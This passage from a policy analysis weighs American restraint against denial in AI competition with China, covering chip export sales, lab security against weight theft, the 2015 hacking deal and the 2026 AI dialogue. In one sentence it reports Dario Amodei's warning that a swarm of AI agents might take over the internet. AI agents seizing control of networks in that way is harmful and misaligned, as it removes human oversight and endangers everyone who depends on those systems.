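The United States can also hold back unilaterally or as part of a bargain. A government that ignores unilateral restraint may still make concessions to get something it wants. Nearly all the good evidence is about denying technology.

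### The years of lightly guarded labs

Until about 2023, American labs published most of their methods and guarded their models lightly. China issued the AIDP and began two rounds of its chip fund during those years, so the labs' openness did not lead Chinese planners to aim lower.

But this is a poor test of restraint. The labs were open for their own convenience, so Beijing had no reason to see their openness as a concession. Also, nobody can observe how China would have planned if the labs had been closed. The record, like the second half of Harold Brown's remark about Soviet weapons, is evidence that a rival has its own drive, but it is little evidence of how strongly that rival reacts to US actions.

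The downside of light security is easier to document. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI supercomputers while he secretly worked with Chinese technology companies. He had started uploading the files in 2022, and a jury convicted him in January 2026. China made no identifiable concession in return for this kind of access, though nobody had asked for one.

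### The chips Beijing turned down

Chip sales are a better test, because Washington deliberately loosened a restriction and China could respond by buying. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within the 2023 export controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration began requiring licences for it, which stopped sales. In July it agreed to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

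China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 over possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Officials then pressed Chinese companies not to buy the chip. Nvidia sold about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended that October, a tiny fraction of its earlier sales in China.

In December 2025 Trump cleared sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. The Commerce Department then approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Tencent and ByteDance, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). The chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told the Senate that Chinese companies had not bought any.

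That changed slightly over the summer. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that a "very small quantity" had now shipped. On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop selling H200s in China (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). Three days later Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said China could still buy the chip under licence but had placed few orders (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Jensen Huang has since returned to run Nvidia, and it is unclear whether he will stick to Kress's decision.

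Lutnick and Kessler both had a reason to make the sales sound small. *Lutnick stalled curbing Nvidia chip sales to China* (Caputo and Curi, 2026) cites sources who said Lutnick had held up chip curbs that Trump had approved three times. *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* (The Information) cites three people who said Kessler had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. But Bessent, who was on the other side of that dispute, gave much the same account of the sales, so it is probably right.

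Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips much more than their government did. In July Beijing was considering letting Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others buy 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested, according to *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026). Washington was willing to sell the chips, so it was mainly Beijing that held the companies back.

They also got American computing power in other ways. Some legally rented Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, a practice that American officials were examining by August (Stanciuc 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*). Others used smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling need one to two kilowatts, that is roughly 750,000 to 1.5 million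 chips.

Their public evidence comes from trade figures. By value, China records 75 times more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records exporting to China. Much of that gap has an innocent explanation, because China records where goods were made while Taiwan records where it first ships them, and the figures include ordinary servers. But the high average price of servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia suggests that many contained AI chips.

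The reopened sales did not make Beijing abandon self-reliance, even though Chinese companies badly wanted the chips. The sales may have failed to reassure Beijing because Washington did not present them as a goodwill gesture. In July 2025 Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times later reported that Chinese officials found his remarks insulting, and that this helped turn them against the H20.

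The offer also fails Andrew Kydd's test of a reassuring concession, because a United States that wanted lasting control over Chinese AI would have been happy to sell second-rate chips, take a share of the price and keep the power to cut off supply. So Chinese officials could reasonably see the offer as part of the threat.

### Bargains over hacking and rare earths

The closest precedent for a bargain about theft dates from September 2015, when Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets to benefit its companies. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage against governments and armies. They also set up a hotline and regular ministerial talks on cybercrime.

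Obama gave up very little, because according to his officials the United States already did not steal secrets for its companies. But he did hold back sanctions. In April 2015 he had given himself the power to sanction foreign hackers and companies that profited from their hacking, and by late August his officials were preparing sanctions on Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official to Washington two weeks before the summit, and Obama did not impose the sanctions.

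Chinese hacking of companies did fall. In June 2016 the American security company FireEye published a study of 72 groups that it linked to China. It counted 262 break-ins since early 2013 and found that the monthly number had dropped by roughly 90% in two years. But the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. American prosecutors had charged five Chinese military hackers in May 2014, and Xi was reorganising the army and cracking down on officers who earned money on the side. Hacking may also have fallen less than the count suggests, if the work passed from clumsy army units to civilian spies who were harder to detect.

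The improvement did not last. FireEye had found 13 groups still breaking into companies after the agreement. By late 2018 American officials were openly accusing China of violating it, and that December prosecutors charged two members of the hacking group APT10, which they tied to China's Ministry of State Security. Relations had soured by then over tariffs and the bans on ZTE and Huawei, so it is hard to say whether Beijing had always planned to cheat or had stopped seeing a reason to comply.

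The agreement probably did reduce theft by Chinese hackers, perhaps for a year or two. It would have done much less to protect model weights. A company that suffers one break-in instead of ten loses fewer secrets, but a single theft of a lab's weights gives the thief the whole model. A Chinese promise not to steal could reduce the number of attempts, but the lab would still need to stop the rest.

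A more recent deal had clearer results. In late September 2025, the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. On 9 October, China responded with broad export controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. After Trump and Xi met in South Korea in late October, each side suspended its new measures for a year.

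China's controls thus rose and fell with American ones, which shows that China reacts strongly to US policy and that American restraint in denying technology can win concessions when the other side has agreed on what it will give in return. The results were still incomplete a year later. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two leaders extended their trade truce by two months in September 2026, while American officials were still trying to get rare-earth shipments back to "appropriate levels". China made concessions on minerals but did not offer to slow its work on AI or chips.

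### The AI dialogue and incident channel

The two governments began to bargain over AI itself in 2026. Trump and Xi agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met in Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In September, during Xi's state visit to Washington, they set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

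| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the forum | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Agreed topics | Risks and benefits | Risks and benefits |
| Incident channel | Yes | Yes |
| Further aims | Sharing ways to test models before release; keeping humans in charge | None listed |

"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. Neither government promised to build less, sell more or change how it guards its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning. One expert it cites thought a technical failure could still look like an attack.

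Both governments also limited what they expected from the talks. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, his science adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). When a journalist asked whether the channel reflected American thinking more than Chinese, China's foreign ministry repeated that the United Nations should lead on AI, but said it was willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Sputnik's Chinese service.

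Asia Times (2026) reports that Chinese state media and other commentators described the American request for talks as a sign that Washington feared it was losing. The deterrence model predicts this interpretation, but state media have reasons to flatter their own side whatever they think.

Washington kept the talks going without easing pressure. It issued its November chip rule three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the meeting went ahead. Bessent said the two leaders agreed there that AI should never launch a major military operation without human involvement. This extended a 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both promises require little of either government, since neither army wants to let software run a war and neither government has explained how the other could check compliance.

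Even so, talks like these could reduce one risk of hardening the labs, which is that China would lose whatever reassurance its spies bring home. Officials could provide some of that reassurance through this channel without leaving the weights exposed, for instance by telling China about a dangerous failure before rumours spread.

### Two paths for American chip policy

*Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 paper from the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates the possible downside of further restraint over chips. It compares the computing power installed in the United States with all the computing power Chinese firms can use, including what they rent abroad.

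In the first scenario Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese firms rent American chips through large US cloud companies. In the second, his administration and Congress restrict rentals, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences, which doubles the American lead from 6 times to 12 times in 2027. Rhodium varies how well Chinese chip factories do within each scenario:

| US policy | US lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Lead in 2030 if it grows strongly |
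|---|---|---|---|
| Deals with China | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement leaves the United States further ahead in every column. But China pursues self-reliance in both scenarios, and Rhodium treats the success of China's factories as independent of American policy. Huang and other critics of the controls dispute this, because they expect strict enforcement to push Chinese chipmakers forward and American sales to hold them back.

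If they are completely right that deals keep Chinese chip output weak and strict enforcement makes it strong, the table shows a fivefold American lead in 2030 on either path. Restraint would then have given up a much larger lead in 2027 without gaining a larger one by 2030.

The two results would still differ. After years of deals, part of China's computing power would sit in American-run clouds, where US officials could monitor it or switch it off. After strict enforcement, more of it would come from Chinese factories that were still growing. Restraint would have given the US leverage and perhaps a weaker competitor in the 2030s. These gains would matter less if AI advances quickly, because the 2027 lead would then matter most.

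Rhodium thinks Washington will probably drift between the two paths, partly because it fears Chinese retaliation, while Beijing stays committed to self-reliance. The ratios also don't measure how alarmed China would be. If Chinese labs had a twelfth of the American computing power, they would find it harder to match the best US models through their own work and would be more tempted to steal one. Strict chip controls would therefore make lab security more important.

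### Slowing the frontier together

Nobody has properly tested restraint in building AI. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, but it had already built the model and kept improving it. From Beijing's point of view, the company had denied China a powerful tool that Americans could use.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed something closer to real restraint in September. Associated Press' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that he called for a global slowdown, warning that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. He also wanted to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because he thought a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. As Rhodium sums up the reasoning, if the most powerful AI is dangerous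 enough to justify speed limits, the United States can safely obey them only if China slows down too.

The size of the lead shows why he attached that condition. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek thought in May that China was 12 to 18 months behind. If Liang was right and Chinese labs kept their pace, a one-year American pause would use up most or all of the lead. The loss would probably be smaller, because Chinese labs learn a good deal from American models, through distillation and by seeing what works, and a pause would leave them with less to copy. But that depends on good security, because if a lab paused with its best weights exposed, a rival could take them and continue from there.

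Amodei accepted that a global slowdown would require Chinese cooperation, but he was asking for it while the United States kept China from buying the chips it would need to catch up. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. Trump also rejected the idea, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins".

By Kydd's logic, such an offer would do little to reassure China, because even a United States that wanted dominance would gladly slow down a little if its rival had to slow down more. An offer to ease chip controls in step with verified Chinese limits would be more informative, because a state seeking dominance would not want to make it. It would also be riskier, since Washington could not take back chips it had already sold.

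#### Whether rules would bind only Americans

Dodge and Hochberg expect any agreement of this kind to fail. They argue that American courts and regulators would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not. They compare this to Germany's evasion of the Treaty of Versailles. They also think that even a rule both sides obeyed would favour China, because a country that is behind gains when everyone slows down.

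They also doubt that anyone could check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but an AI model can switch from drafting a legal document to drafting a phishing campaign without any visible change. They cite as a warning Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civilian nuclear technology. Some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes.

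Their argument is strong against rules on how people use AI but weaker against rules on the amount of computing power, because large data centres need a lot of electricity and chips leave traces in trade records. Nanos and colleagues found signs of smuggling in public statistics, although only after enormous numbers of chips had arrived. This sort of monitoring could therefore catch large-scale cheating but not a small secret project. Similarly, private security companies could see roughly whether China was complying with the 2015 hacking agreement.

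Lab security avoids this problem because it does not depend on Chinese compliance. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about cheating, leaving the labs exposed would be one of the worst concessions the US could make, since China could benefit without signing an agreement.

### Why the chip sales are a weak test of goodwill

A spiral theorist would object that the H20 and H200 sales cannot show what restraint would achieve. Washington had spent seven years cutting off Chinese companies before it made the offer. It blocked H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. A Chinese company that built its data centres around American chips in 2026 would have been relying on the policy not to change again, and the November rule suggests that this would have been a mistake.

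On this account, Beijing's refusal is a reaction to earlier American pressure. That is plausible, and it fits how Chinese chipmakers bought domestic tools because they feared controls that did not yet exist. A fairer test would be a series of US concessions, announced in advance and kept up long enough for Beijing to trust them. The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed such a method for the Cold War in 1962.

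Events the next year gave his idea some support. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states did not, and within two months the superpowers signed a treaty banning such tests. But the Cuban missile crisis had just badly frightened both sides, and both already wanted a treaty. An earlier informal pause in testing had ended in September 1961, when the Soviet Union suddenly began a large series of tests. The wider Cold War record that Trachtenberg and colleagues assembled gives the idea little support.

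The objection also weakens the case for using restraint to calm China now. In Richardson's equations, a rival's effort returns to its old level once the provocation ends, but Chinese chip policy has not worked that way. US pressure gave China's toolmakers their first reliable customers, and neither those companies nor Beijing's distrust disappeared when Nvidia could sell there again. If reactions are this hard to reverse, loosening chip controls late will achieve little, but avoiding a new provocation could help a good deal.

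This is a reason for the United States to be careful about how it hardens its labs, particularly about bringing in the military and intelligence agencies, but it is a poor reason to leave the weights exposed. A theft of weights is even harder to undo than a provocation, and Washington can try to reassure China through chip sales or talks, which it can stop if they do not work.
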